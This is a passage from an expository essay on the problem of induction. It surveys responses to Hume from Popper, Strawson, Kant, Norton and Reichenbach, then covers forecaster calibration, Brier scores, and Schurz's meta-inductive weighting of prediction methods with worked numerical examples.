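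Some people have concluded that no method of learning is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because that conclusion depends on treating all histories as equally probable. Doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, as it did with the sequences of swans.

We can drop that assumption and still get a discouraging result. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and counts a method as successful on a sequence if it eventually makes no more mistakes. Once that happens, the method's own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence on which the method succeeds is therefore fixed by some finite beginning, so we can put all these sequences into a numbered list. The sequences on which it fails are too many to list. Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which succeeds only where the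 original fails. We can make one by reversing every prediction. So no method is guaranteed to succeed whatever the world is like, though failure need not be probable, since someone could give all their prior probability to the sequences where a method succeeds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every method needs some bias, but deny that this leaves all methods without justification. Many standard methods take both the data and a model that specifies which possibilities to consider. They think we should ask whether a method does as well as it can *relative to* the model. The table applies this idea to the oatmeal. Both methods guess "tasty" on the first day. After that, one predicts the same as the day before and the other predicts the opposite.

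| History | Mistakes if we predict the same | Mistakes if we predict the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty every day | 0 | 2 |
| Never tasty | 1 | 3 |
| Tasty, not, tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Not, tasty, not | 3 | 1 |

If the oatmeal never changes in the model, predicting the same is better in both of the histories the model allows, and if the oatmeal alternates, predicting the opposite is better. So someone who has good grounds for a model has good grounds for choosing one method over another. This is a real justification, and statisticians and engineers usually defend their methods this way.

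It doesn't justify the model, though. In the standard theory of learning from examples, the guarantees assume that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, which is Yang's assumption again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that we can defend each model using what we know about its subject, without a general principle that justifies them all. They share this idea with the philosopher John Norton. A brewer, for example, might know why one batch should resemble the next, though Hume would ask how the brewer came to know that.

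### Assuming only that a computer could do it

Another option is to assume much less about the world. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction based on computer programs. A simple version gives some prior probability to every process whose outcome probabilities a computer could calculate. If the true process is one of these, the method's predictions will almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

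This assumption is far weaker than identity. It covers coins with any fixed probability that a computer could calculate, coins that alternate, and even the demon's coin, since a short program can track the share of heads and switch between 0.6 and 0.4. A person using this method would eventually learn to predict the demon's switches.

But as Sterkenburg explains, it is still an assumption about unobserved cases. Nature may follow no rule that a computer could apply, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether it does.

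The method also has a serious drawback, which is that no computer can carry it out. The reason comes from an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against Carnap. For any prediction method that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, an outcome to which the method gives a probability of no more than one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the method, yet the method never learns to predict it. So no computable method can learn every computable sequence.

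People can use computable approximations instead, but then they lose the general guarantee. Even the ideal method is guaranteed to succeed only in the long run. The probability it gives to a particular finite sequence depends on its user's priors, and choosing those amounts to choosing a programming language. According to Sterkenburg, there is no limit to how far the probabilities from two such choices can differ on a given sequence. A prediction for tomorrow based on a finite record therefore still depends on the choice of language.

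## Answers to Hume that calculate no probability

Anyone who estimates θ from a record has to assume that θ will stay the same, and the mathematics of probability doesn't supply that assumption. Many philosophers have tried to answer Hume without calculating a probability. Some, beginning with Hume himself, thought that people can manage without an argument for the assumption, while others tried to provide one.

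### Custom

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the section of the *Enquiry* that follows his argument, Hume attributes the step from past to future to custom. By this he means a tendency to do something again, produced by repetition and not by reasoning. Someone who has always found heat with flame expects heat when they see a flame. They can no more prevent this than they can help loving a person who has been kind to them.

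Hume also uses custom to explain why people draw a conclusion from many instances that they wouldn't draw from one. Reasoning about one circle, he says, leads to the same conclusions as surveying all the circles in the universe, but forming a habit takes repetition. He thinks it's better that we make these inferences by instinct than by reasoning, because reasoning is slow, infants can't do it, and adults often get it wrong. He compares this instinct with our ability to move our limbs without knowing anything about the muscles.

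Hume thought some habits of expectation were better than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gave rules in the *Treatise* for judging causes and effects. One is that when several different things have the same effect, the cause must be something they share. He also allowed that a single careful experiment can reveal a cause, because we already have "millions" of experiences of similar causes having similar effects.

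The usual objection is that Hume has explained why people have these expectations but has not justified them. Russell insisted on this distinction, and his example of the chicken shows that expectations formed by habit can be wrong. Popper took up another of Russell's examples, a person whose mental habits don't follow the rules of induction. If induction rests only on habit, we can say only that this person thinks differently from most people, not that they think badly.

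Hume might reply that our habits fit the world, since he speaks of a "pre-established harmony" between nature and our ideas. His evidence is that our thoughts "have still, we find, gone on in the same train" as events. This evidence is only about the past, and he had already argued that nobody can have any other kind.

On Hume's view, people treat a probability as fixed only out of custom. Yang comes close to this view when he says that identity rests on practicality. But Hume called his solution sceptical, whereas Yang concludes that science deserves to be called truth.

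### Conjectures and refutations

Popper accepted Hume's argument but denied that science uses induction. In his view, scientists conjecture a law, deduce a prediction from it and check whether the prediction is true. For example, if all swans are white, then the swan on the lake is white. If that swan is black, it follows by deduction that not all swans are white. If it is white, the scientists have not shown that the law is true, or even probable, and they go on testing it.

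Yang has two objections to this. He takes the first from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who pointed out that scientists rely on other theories when they test one. If a planet is not where an astronomer predicted, the telescope's optics may be at fault. Yang also objects that a report of a black swan assumes that the senses are always correct, and he says Popper didn't realise this.

Popper had discussed the problem at length. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he wrote that even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond anything we observe, since to call something water is to say how it would behave in other circumstances. He concluded that scientists *decide* to accept such reports, and can test them further if someone doubts them. Refutations are therefore provisional, which people may find unsatisfying. Yang's charge is also too strong, because someone who reports a black swan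 needs their senses to be right that time, not always. Yang must also trust observers in order to count the white swans.

Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, made a more serious objection about prediction. Suppose an engineer must choose between two formulas for the load that a bridge will bear tomorrow. One has passed thousands of tests, and the other is untested. Nobody has refuted either, so deduction alone gives the engineer no reason to prefer the first. Popper would say that the first is better "corroborated". If this means only that the formula has done well in past tests, it gives the engineer no information about tomorrow, but if it is a reason to rely on the formula tomorrow, it looks like induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes it as doubtful that deduction alone can give an adequate account of scientific method.

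Popper replied that we have to act on some theory, and that it is rational to choose the one that has best survived criticism, without supposing it to be reliable. But the tested formula has a rival that gives the same loads until midnight and different loads afterwards, and this rival has survived the same tests. Popper could dismiss it as contrived, but then he would be relying on more than deduction and test results. Yang's charge that Popper took an "evasive attitude" to Hume's problem is fair on this point.

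Popper could treat a fixed probability as one more conjecture for people to test. Suppose they conjecture that the demon's coin has a 0.5 probability of heads on every toss. In the 1,500 tosses after the demon's first change, they expect about 750 heads but get about 900. If the conjecture were true, a result that high would occur less than once in a trillion such series. No number of heads strictly contradicts a probability of one half, so Popper needed an extra rule by which scientists treat such improbable results as refutations. With that rule, they would soon reject the conjecture. But it would have passed its tests in the first 1,500 tosses, and by Popper's own account that gave them no reason to expect it to pass the next test.

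### What "reasonable" means

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that Hume's demand rests on a confusion. Suppose a vet believes a drug is safe for cats because she has given it to hundreds of cats of all ages and breeds and has never seen it harm one. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), Strawson argued that having evidence like this is what we *mean* by having good grounds. He thought it true by definition that a reasonable person believes things in proportion to the evidence, and that more instances in more varied circumstances are stronger evidence.

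Strawson argues that we can ask whether a particular induction is reasonable, but not whether induction as a whole is. He compares this with the law. We can find out whether an act is legal by consulting the law, but it makes no sense to ask whether the whole legal system is legal, because there is no further legal standard to judge it by.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour objects that we want to know whether inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and that following the usual standards may not ensure that they are. Even if we can't sensibly ask whether the legal system is legal, as Strawson says, we can ask whether it is just or whether it prevents crime. Similarly, we can ask whether people who follow our standards of evidence will make true predictions. Strawson accepts that this is a separate question. He calls it a "contingent, factual matter" whether induction will continue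 to succeed, and defends only the claim that induction is rational. But Hume wanted to know why we should expect the next loaf to nourish us, and we can't answer that by defining "reasonable".

People who project "blight" could teach their children that, after seeing a hundred black ravens, it is "reasonable" to expect a white one. Strawson could rightly say that they have changed the meaning of "reasonable", but neither side would learn from this what colour the next raven will be.

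Strawson would not require proof that θ is fixed before calling an estimate reasonable. He would ask how varied the record is, which is not a factor in Yang's formula. The formula gives the same confidence for a thousand black ravens from one wood as for a thousand from twenty countries. By Strawson's standard, the second record is much better evidence. It also gives people a better chance of noticing if the probability differs from place to place, though not if it is about to change everywhere.

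Crispin Wright developed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that some principles are so basic that inquiry depends on them as a door depends on its hinges. Wright thinks we are entitled to hold the uniformity principle without an argument for it. This would give estimation the premise it lacks, but Salmon had already complained that adopting principles nobody can justify makes scientific method "a matter of faith".

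### Causation as a condition of experience

Kant, who said that Hume had interrupted his "dogmatic slumber", thought he could prove a principle of this kind. Hume assumed that reasoning without experience can establish only claims that people can't deny without contradicting themselves, such as that bachelors are unmarried. Kant thought it could also establish some claims that people can deny without contradiction, including that every event has a cause.

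Kant starts from the fact that we experience events, and asks what makes this possible. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he compares looking at a house with watching a ship go downstream. We can look at the roof and the cellar in either order, but we have to see the ship upstream before we see it further down. Kant thought that we can recognise the ship's movement as an event, rather than just a series of impressions, only if we take its positions to follow one another according to a rule. Hume had tried to derive the idea of causation from our experience of events, but Kant replied that we could not experience events without that idea.

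Kant argued that we can't have experience without the category of causality. Yang objects that if we can't derive causality from induction, it is "more brutal" simply to assert it as a category of the mind. That would be a good objection to a mere assertion, but a critic of Kant has to show what is wrong with his argument.

But even if Kant's argument succeeds, it proves too little to answer Hume. If bread stopped nourishing people because its hidden composition had changed, that event would still have a cause. Even if the same cause must always have the same effect, as a follower of Kant could reply, the person eating the bread can't tell whether it is exactly the same as before. Kant accepted that we have to learn particular laws of nature from experience. Keynes complained that philosophers who followed Kant in looking for a "transcendental solution" had failed to meet Hume's arguments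 on their own ground.

The principle that every event has a cause also doesn't ensure that any probability stays fixed. Every toss of the demon's coin has a cause, and the demon follows a rule when it changes the probability of heads. So Kant's principle isn't the premise that estimation needs, though Yang is wrong to say that Kant evaded Hume's problem.

### Laws as explanations

The chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If we saw a coin do this, we would conclude that it was biased, because a bias explains the run much better than luck does. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, BonJour and the British philosopher John Foster all thought that similar reasoning could justify induction. *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction* (Beebee 2011) sets out Armstrong's version, which goes roughly as follows for ravens.

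1. All the ravens that anyone has observed have been black.
2. The best explanation is that there is a law of nature that ravens are black.
3. If there is such a law, the ravens that nobody has observed are black too.

Step 2 relies on inference to the best explanation, which Armstrong called "part of what it is to be rational". For this step, a law has to explain why the observed ravens are black, so it must be more than the fact that all ravens are black. Part of that fact is that the observed ravens are black, which can't explain itself, and the rest is that the unobserved ravens are black, which doesn't explain the colour of the ones we have seen. Armstrong therefore took a law to be a real connection between properties, so that being a raven *makes* a bird black.

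Supporters of the argument also apply it to mixed records. If a coin has landed heads in 60 per cent of a long series of tosses, they say, the best explanation is that it has a 0.6 probability of heads, on future tosses as well as past ones. This would give Yang both his estimate and his fixed probability. The estimate is the weaker part, at least for short records. A coin with a 0.7 probability of heads gives seven heads in ten tosses about 27 per cent of the time, and a fair coin about 12 per cent of the time, yet few people would think a bias the better explanation of that result.

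Beebee raises a difficulty about the fixed probability. Suppose that being a raven has made birds black *so far*. This explains the colour of every raven that anyone has seen, but it doesn't imply that the next one will be black. Similarly, she argues, an injury to Liverpool's striker, Torres, can explain why they have not been scoring against weak teams, even though it doesn't imply when he will be back.

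Foster argued that a law that holds for a limited period is "more mysterious" than a permanent one, because we would want to know why it ended when it did. Beebee replies that the "so far" explanation leaves the future open, without specifying any moment when the law ends. She adds that people find a change in the laws more puzzling than no change because they already expect the laws to continue, and the sceptic wants to know what justifies that expectation.

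Eduardo Castro defended Armstrong by arguing that one timeless law replaces a separate "so far" explanation for each moment. Psillos (2017), in *Induction and Natural Necessities*, answers that we need only suppose that the connections in nature may have a "best before" date, without saying when it is, and don't need a separate explanation for each moment. Castro (2019) replied in *Best Before Date Necessity*.

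The argument from explanation does give us good reason to reject luck, since a hundred black ravens in a row would be extremely improbable by luck but certain if a law made ravens black. But a law that will break down next year also makes them certain, so seeing them does not change the odds between a lasting law and a temporary one, as with the swans in Raleigh. Someone who thinks that lasting laws are better explanations can supply the premise that estimation lacks. They may well be reasonable to think so, but they are assuming a form of the uniformity principle.

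### Local facts in place of a general rule

Norton (2024) argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that the search for a general premise is a mistake, because there are no universal rules of induction. In his view, each induction depends on facts about its own subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, a chemist can conclude that the rest will too, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. There are exceptions, such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. No such fact supports the conclusion that the 39-year-old will be under 40 on the next birthday, as on every one before.

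The philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who have similar views, think Hume confused the claim that every induction presupposes something with the claim that there is one thing every induction presupposes. The second doesn't follow from the first, just as it doesn't follow from everyone's having a mother that everyone has the same mother. If there is no single principle behind all inductions, nobody has to use that principle to justify itself, and Hume's circle disappears. But the chemist's fact about elements needs support from other inductions, which depend on other facts that need support in turn, so a regress replaces the circle.

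Popper had used a regress against induction. He argued that a principle of induction would need a higher principle to justify it, which would need a still higher one, without end. In a draft of his chapter on the problem, Norton agrees that this regress is hopeless, because after a step or two nobody can say what the higher principles would be. But he thinks his own regress only leads us through ordinary science.

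For example, physicists are sure that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, because energy is always conserved. In the 1860s, the German physicist Hermann Helmholtz lectured on the evidence for conservation of energy, discussing pendulums, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. Each of these cases relied on earlier experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Sometimes the support runs in both directions. Archaeologists use historical records to check radiocarbon dates, and vice versa. Norton thinks that such circles are harmless, and compares them with an arch, in which the stones hold one another up.

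Okasha is more cautious, and says that "perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all". He also thinks that committing ourselves to a fixed rule is less than fully rational, since any rule works only if the world is a certain way. He has suggested Bayesian updating as an example of learning without rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that updating by Bayes's theorem is itself a rule, shared by all Bayesian inductions.

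John Worrall and Tom Kelly asked Norton how anyone could have made the *first* induction. At that point people would have known only particular facts, such as the temperature at which one sample melted. To generalise, they would have needed a general fact about elements, which they could have learned only by induction. Norton admits that they were right about his original 2003 account. He now says that scientists can adopt the general fact as a provisional hypothesis and look for support for it later, much as builders support an unfinished arch with a wooden frame.

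This is a good description of how sciences develop, but all the support comes from the past. A rival science could have the same laws until the end of this year and different ones afterwards. Its claims would support one another just as well as those of ordinary science, and they would fit every measurement made so far. Norton argues that competition between theories is unstable because a small advantage in evidence helps one of them to gain more, but neither of these sciences can gain even a small advantage before the year ends. Scientists would sensibly ask for evidence that the laws will change, but a sceptic could just as well ask for evidence that they will stay the same.

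People also expected night to follow day long before they knew why it does. Alexander Jackson has objected that Norton's theory may leave them with no warrant for expecting it. Norton refuses to speculate about what imaginary people who know no science could infer. He says his theory concerns logical relations between propositions, regardless of what anyone believes, and that an inference has a warrant if the relevant facts hold. On this view, Hume's eater of bread reasons well if loaves that look alike have much the same composition. But Hume wanted a reason that the eater could give, and the eater may know nothing about the composition of bread.

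Norton's approach suggests how to defend the assumption that a probability stays fixed in a particular case, though it gives no general reason to think that probabilities do. A coin's probability of landing heads depends on its shape and on how people toss it, and metal coins keep their shape for years. A chicken's probability of being fed depends on the farmer's plans, which may include selling it. Yang's formula gives the same figure for both after equally long unbroken runs of heads and feedings, but someone who knows about metal and farmers has reason to trust the figure for the coin and doubt it for the chicken. Hume could ask how that person knows that metal will keep its shape, and Norton would answer with further facts from physics.

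## Judging estimates by their record, without assuming a fixed probability

Norton would look for facts about metal or farmers before trusting an estimate, but Reichenbach thought people had good reason to use the observed-frequency rule even if they knew nothing about the subject. He accepted Hume's argument that nobody can show that induction will work. But he compared using induction to operating on a gravely ill patient, which a doctor recommends because nothing else could help, even though the doctor can't promise success.

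### Reichenbach's bet

Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find the limit of a frequency. In an endless series of trials, the share of successes has a limit if, for any margin, however small, the share eventually stays within that margin of one fixed number. The observed-frequency rule estimates the limit as the share of successes so far. If there is a limit, these estimates will eventually stay as close to it as we like. If there isn't one, no method can find it, so the rule will succeed if any method can.

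This argument assumes less than Yang does. If it rains every other day forever, the share of rainy days has a limit of one half, even if the probability of rain is 0 one day and 1 the next. Reichenbach doesn't even assume that there is a limit. He treats each estimate as a bet that the limit exists and is near the share observed so far.

Countless other rules have the same guarantee. Laplace's rule and every rule in Johnson's family with a finite k have it. So does a rule that gives an estimate of 0.1 for the first million trials, whatever happens, and uses the observed share after that. Whatever estimate someone wants to make today, some rule with Reichenbach's guarantee gives it. Reichenbach replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the observed-frequency rule is the easiest to handle and carries the smallest risk. But ease of use doesn't make a rule accurate.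 As for risk, Laplace's rule has a smaller mean squared error than the observed-frequency rule for most values of θ.

Formal learning theory, which extends Reichenbach's approach, narrows the choice of rules by requiring more than eventual success. Suppose the question is whether all swans are white. Someone who answers yes until they see a black swan will change their mind at most once. Someone who starts with no must switch to yes at some point if they keep seeing white swans, or they would never reach the truth if all swans are white. A black swan could then make them switch back. So anyone who wants to reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind should start with yes. This is a reason to prefer one rule to another, but it doesn't make the next swan any more likely to be white, and Howson denied that the theory solves Hume's problem.

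Reichenbach's guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular stretch of trials. Any finite record is compatible with any limit, so 10,000 white swans in a row don't rule out a limit of zero for the frequency of white swans. Salmon and BonJour both objected that people need induction to work in the short run. Reichenbach advised a man who wants to fish in unexplored waters to cast his net, since otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. Marc Lange points out that this assumes there is nothing to lose by trying, which may not be true for a patient having surgery.

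In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg considers the most destructive objection to be that events can be predictable even if their frequency has no limit. Suppose one dry day is followed by two rainy days, then four dry, then eight rainy, with each spell twice as long as the last. The share of rainy days swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict the weather perfectly. A clairvoyant could do so even without a pattern. Reichenbach answered that we could only find out that the clairvoyant was reliable by keeping a record of their predictions and expecting their success to continue, which is induction again. This shows that induction can recognise a better method, but not that estimating frequencies would do as well as that method.

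### Scoring a forecaster

To compare methods by their records, we need a way to score them. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and it rains, the forecast wasn't exactly wrong, but we can check how often it rained on all the days when they said 30 per cent. A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on about 30 per cent of those days, about 70 per cent of the days when they said 70 per cent, and so on. The statistician Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that this resembles the definition of probability as a frequency but doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. We don't have to assume that rain was equally probable on any two of the days.

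Suppose a forecaster said 0.2 on fifty days, with rain on ten of them, and 0.7 on another fifty, with rain on thirty. The forecasts of 0.2 were exactly right on average, and the forecasts of 0.7 were 0.1 too high. The calibration score squares these gaps and averages them over all the days:

0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005

The Brier score instead compares each forecast with what happened that day, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and averages the squared differences. For this forecaster it is 0.205. The difference of 0.2 between the two scores is the refinement score. For each group of days with the same forecast, we multiply the share of rainy days by the share of dry ones, then average over the groups, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.2. A forecaster gets a low refinement score by sorting the days into groups in which it almost always or almost never rains. A perfect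 score is zero on all three measures.

Suppose now that it rains every other day without fail. The table scores four forecasters.

| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A forecaster who says 0.5 every day can be perfectly calibrated while completely missing a pattern in the outcomes. Foster and Vohra (2011) observe in *Calibration* that a forecaster who follows the pattern with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 can be far more useful, despite being slightly miscalibrated. For this reason, Foster and Hart recommend in *Calibeating* using the Brier score to test expertise.

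The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 expects a squared loss of 0.21 if they say 0.7 and 0.30 if they say 1. If we scored the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead, they would expect a loss of 0.42 if they said 0.7 and 0.30 if they said 1, so they would do better to exaggerate.

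Real forecasters' records vary a great deal. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, who found that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied pundits who made long-range forecasts about politics and the economy between 1985 and 2005. In the results Foster and Vohra quote, optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios that came true only 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones that came true 12 per cent of the time. If every one of the optimists' forecasts was exactly 65 per cent, their Brier score was about 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 per cent every time.

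Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while Tetlock's optimists were predicting events ten years ahead, which probably explains some of the difference.

We can check stated margins of error in the same way. If a forecaster gives a range for each day's maximum temperature and claims to be 75 per cent sure of it, the maximum should fall within the range on about three days in four. Yang's confidence levels are harder to check, because nobody observes θ. After ten white swans, we can see whether the next swan is white, but we can't observe whether its probability of being white was above 0.9. A record therefore tests forecasts of the next event, such as those from Laplace's rule, more directly than it tests Yang's intervals.

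### Certain to be calibrated

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. If a forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and she updates by Bayes's theorem and learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, she must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. She must be equally certain of this for Sundays, days after rain, or any other endless selection of days, as long as she chooses whether to include each day before seeing its weather.

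Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. The forecast is the person's probability of rain given everything they know, so whatever has happened before, they expect today's error to be zero on average. The errors are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, as they do for draws from an urn. Each variance is at most 1/4, so the average error over n days has a variance of at most 1/(4n), or 0.000025 for 10,000 days. By Chebyshev's inequality, the person must be at least 99 per cent sure, before they start, that their average forecast will be within 0.05 of the share of rainy days.

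Bernoulli's theorem gives a similar guarantee, but only if θ is the same on every trial. Dawid's theorem doesn't require that, but its 99 per cent, unlike Bernoulli's, is the forecaster's own probability. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but Kadane didn't expect them to stay certain for many days once they saw the actual weather.

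Dawid himself found the theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the maximum has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 per cent of days. A sensible person would start naming higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has already taken the whole record into account in choosing today's temperature, so they must attribute their bad record to chance. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer program for diagnosing patients, and replace them if they do badly, even though this is incoherent. Kadane replied, correctly, that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run, but a coherent forecaster also makes claims about finite records. If their average probability differs from the observed frequency by more than 0.05 after 10,000 days,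 something has happened to which they gave a probability of at most 1 per cent.

According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), coherent people always expect to be calibrated if they know how all the earlier events turned out. Without that knowledge, they expect it only under further conditions.

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out by letting the weather depend on the forecasts. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simple version in which it snows whenever the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, so either the low forecasts or the high ones will always be badly wrong. Putnam used the same trick against computable methods of prediction.

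Belot goes further and shows that, for any forecaster, the sequences on which they are calibrated form a meagre set, which is negligibly small in one mathematical sense. A game illustrates this. Two people take turns extending a sequence of snowy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the other doesn't. The second player can always win, because however long the forecaster has done well, a long enough run of contrary weather will undo it. Yet the Bayesian gives all the sequences on which they fail a total probability of zero. A Bayesian can fairly reply that a meagre set need not be improbable, but that zero comes from their own prior, which Belot is asking them to doubt.

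### Passing the test without knowing the weather

In Belot's version, the weather reacts to the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster pick forecasts at random, so that an opponent who chooses the weather can't know what the forecast will be. If the forecaster picks at random between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, the opponent can't make it snow only on the days when the forecast is 0.49. Foster and Vohra proved that, by randomising suitably, the forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as they like on any sequence.

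Their later paper treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate the probability of snow each day, round it to the nearest permitted forecast and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, if both players can randomise, the forecaster can guarantee the same average result even when moving first. So some random strategy keeps the forecaster nearly calibrated on average against every possible sequence of weather, and following it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

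We might respond with a stricter test that also checks calibration on selected days. The forecaster who says 0.5 in alternating weather fails if we look only at days after rain. Foster and Vohra give a harder case, in which two rainy days and two dry days alternate forever. A constant forecast of 0.5 is then calibrated on both odd-numbered and even-numbered days. That forecast still fails if we look only at days that follow two dry ones, which are always rainy, or only at every fourth day, when the weather is always the same.

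The test becomes very demanding if we check the forecasts on every selection of days that a computer could make. Dawid (1985) showed in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts that pass such a test must agree in the long run. He suggested treating the values they agree on as the objective probabilities of the events, given the information the forecasters used. These probabilities are an attractive replacement for Yang's fixed probability because they make sense even if every day is different. But the forecasts have to agree only in the long run, so two forecasters who will both pass the test can disagree about tomorrow.

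Forecasters can also pass these stricter tests by randomising. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that applies to any test that ends after a finite number of days. If someone who knows the true probabilities would have at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, then someone who knows only how the test works can also have at least a 95 per cent chance, whatever the weather does.

A forecaster's calibration, taken alone, is poor evidence that they know anything about the weather. Comparing forecasters on the same days gives better evidence. If a meteorologist's Brier score is much lower than that of someone who always gives the average frequency of rain, the meteorologist has shown some skill at telling wet days from dry ones. But any score covers only days that have already happened, and Hume was asking about the days still to come. Foster and Vohra likewise describe calibration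 as a guarantee that forecasters who look back from some distant date will find that their forecasts fitted the record.

### Due for a win

It is circular, as Hume described, to argue that induction will keep predicting well because it has predicted well so far. To show how little this argument achieves, Salmon applied the same reasoning to counter-induction, the policy of expecting the opposite of what has happened before. Gamblers who think that a run of losses makes a win more likely reason in much this way. If we tell them that their policy has always lost them money, they can answer that its past failures make it more likely to succeed next time.

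Some philosophers still defend the circular argument, on the grounds that it uses the rule it supports but doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. The philosopher David Papineau says that it is "not supposed to do very much". It lets people who already reason inductively check that their beliefs about induction fit together, a check they could have failed if induction had a bad record. But it doesn't help someone who is deciding whether to reason inductively or like the gambler.

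### Weighting the methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to avoid circular reasoning by proving a result about the policy of following methods with good records, one that holds whether or not those records continue. His approach, meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, describes a game with a pool of any number of methods, such as Laplace's rule, a weather service, an astrologer and a coin. Every method starts with a weight of 1, and each round goes as follows.

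1. Each method predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1.
2. The meta-inductivist predicts the average of these numbers, weighted by the methods' current weights.
3. The event happens, and everyone suffers a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.
4. The meta-inductivist multiplies each method's weight by e raised to the power −η × its loss, where η is a number that controls how quickly bad methods lose influence.

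If one method always predicts rain and another always predicts dry weather, one of them must be right at least half the time. But a forecaster who copies whichever method has done best so far will be wrong every day if the weather is always the opposite of what the leading method predicts. Averaging the predictions avoids this, because the loss from an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses.

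To see how well the mixture does, let L be its total loss over n rounds and L* the total loss of the best of the m methods. At the end, the best method has a weight of e^(−ηL*), so the total weight is at least that. Meanwhile, an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding implies that a round in which the mixture loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). The total started at m, so after n rounds it is at most m × e^(−ηL + nη²/8). Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

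L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / n), and then

L − L* ≤ √(n ln m / 2)

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, and the mixture's total loss is at most 33.9 more than that of the best method, or about 0.034 more per round. The per-round limit rises to about 0.059 with 1,000 methods over the same number of rounds, and falls to about 0.0034 with 10 methods and 100,000 rounds. This choice of η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Schurz instead adjusts η as the game goes on, and his simplified formula gives a looser limit of about 0.085 per round for 10 methods and 1,000 rounds.

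The proof makes no assumption about the events. They could come from the demon's coin, or from an enemy who knows how the mixture works.

Bayesians already use a version of this method. If we set η = 1 and measure a method's loss by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the weights are proportional to the posterior probabilities that Bayes's theorem gives the methods, starting from equal priors. As Sterkenburg explains, the guarantee is also easier to prove and much stronger. With ten methods, the mixture's probability for the whole record is the average of the ten methods' probabilities, so it is at least a tenth of the highest. The mixture's total loss is therefore never more than ln 10, or about 2.3, above the best method's, however long the game lasts. This argument works even if all the hypotheses are false, whereas Bayesians usually justify their updating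 by supposing that one of them is true.

### Does ordinary induction inherit the guarantee?

The mixture will predict badly if all ten methods in its pool do. The no-free-lunch theorem also implies that it will be wrong half the time on average if every history is equally probable. Schurz accepts this and claims only that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable.

Schurz's justification of ordinary induction has two stages. He first argues mathematically that it is reasonable to use meta-induction, because in the long run it will do about as well as any method we have access to. He then observes that inductive methods have so far predicted better than astrology, clairvoyance or guesswork. Meta-induction therefore gives them most weight, and we are justified in favouring them. This argument uses past success to choose methods for the future, but Schurz denies that it is circular,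 because he has justified that kind of inference separately.

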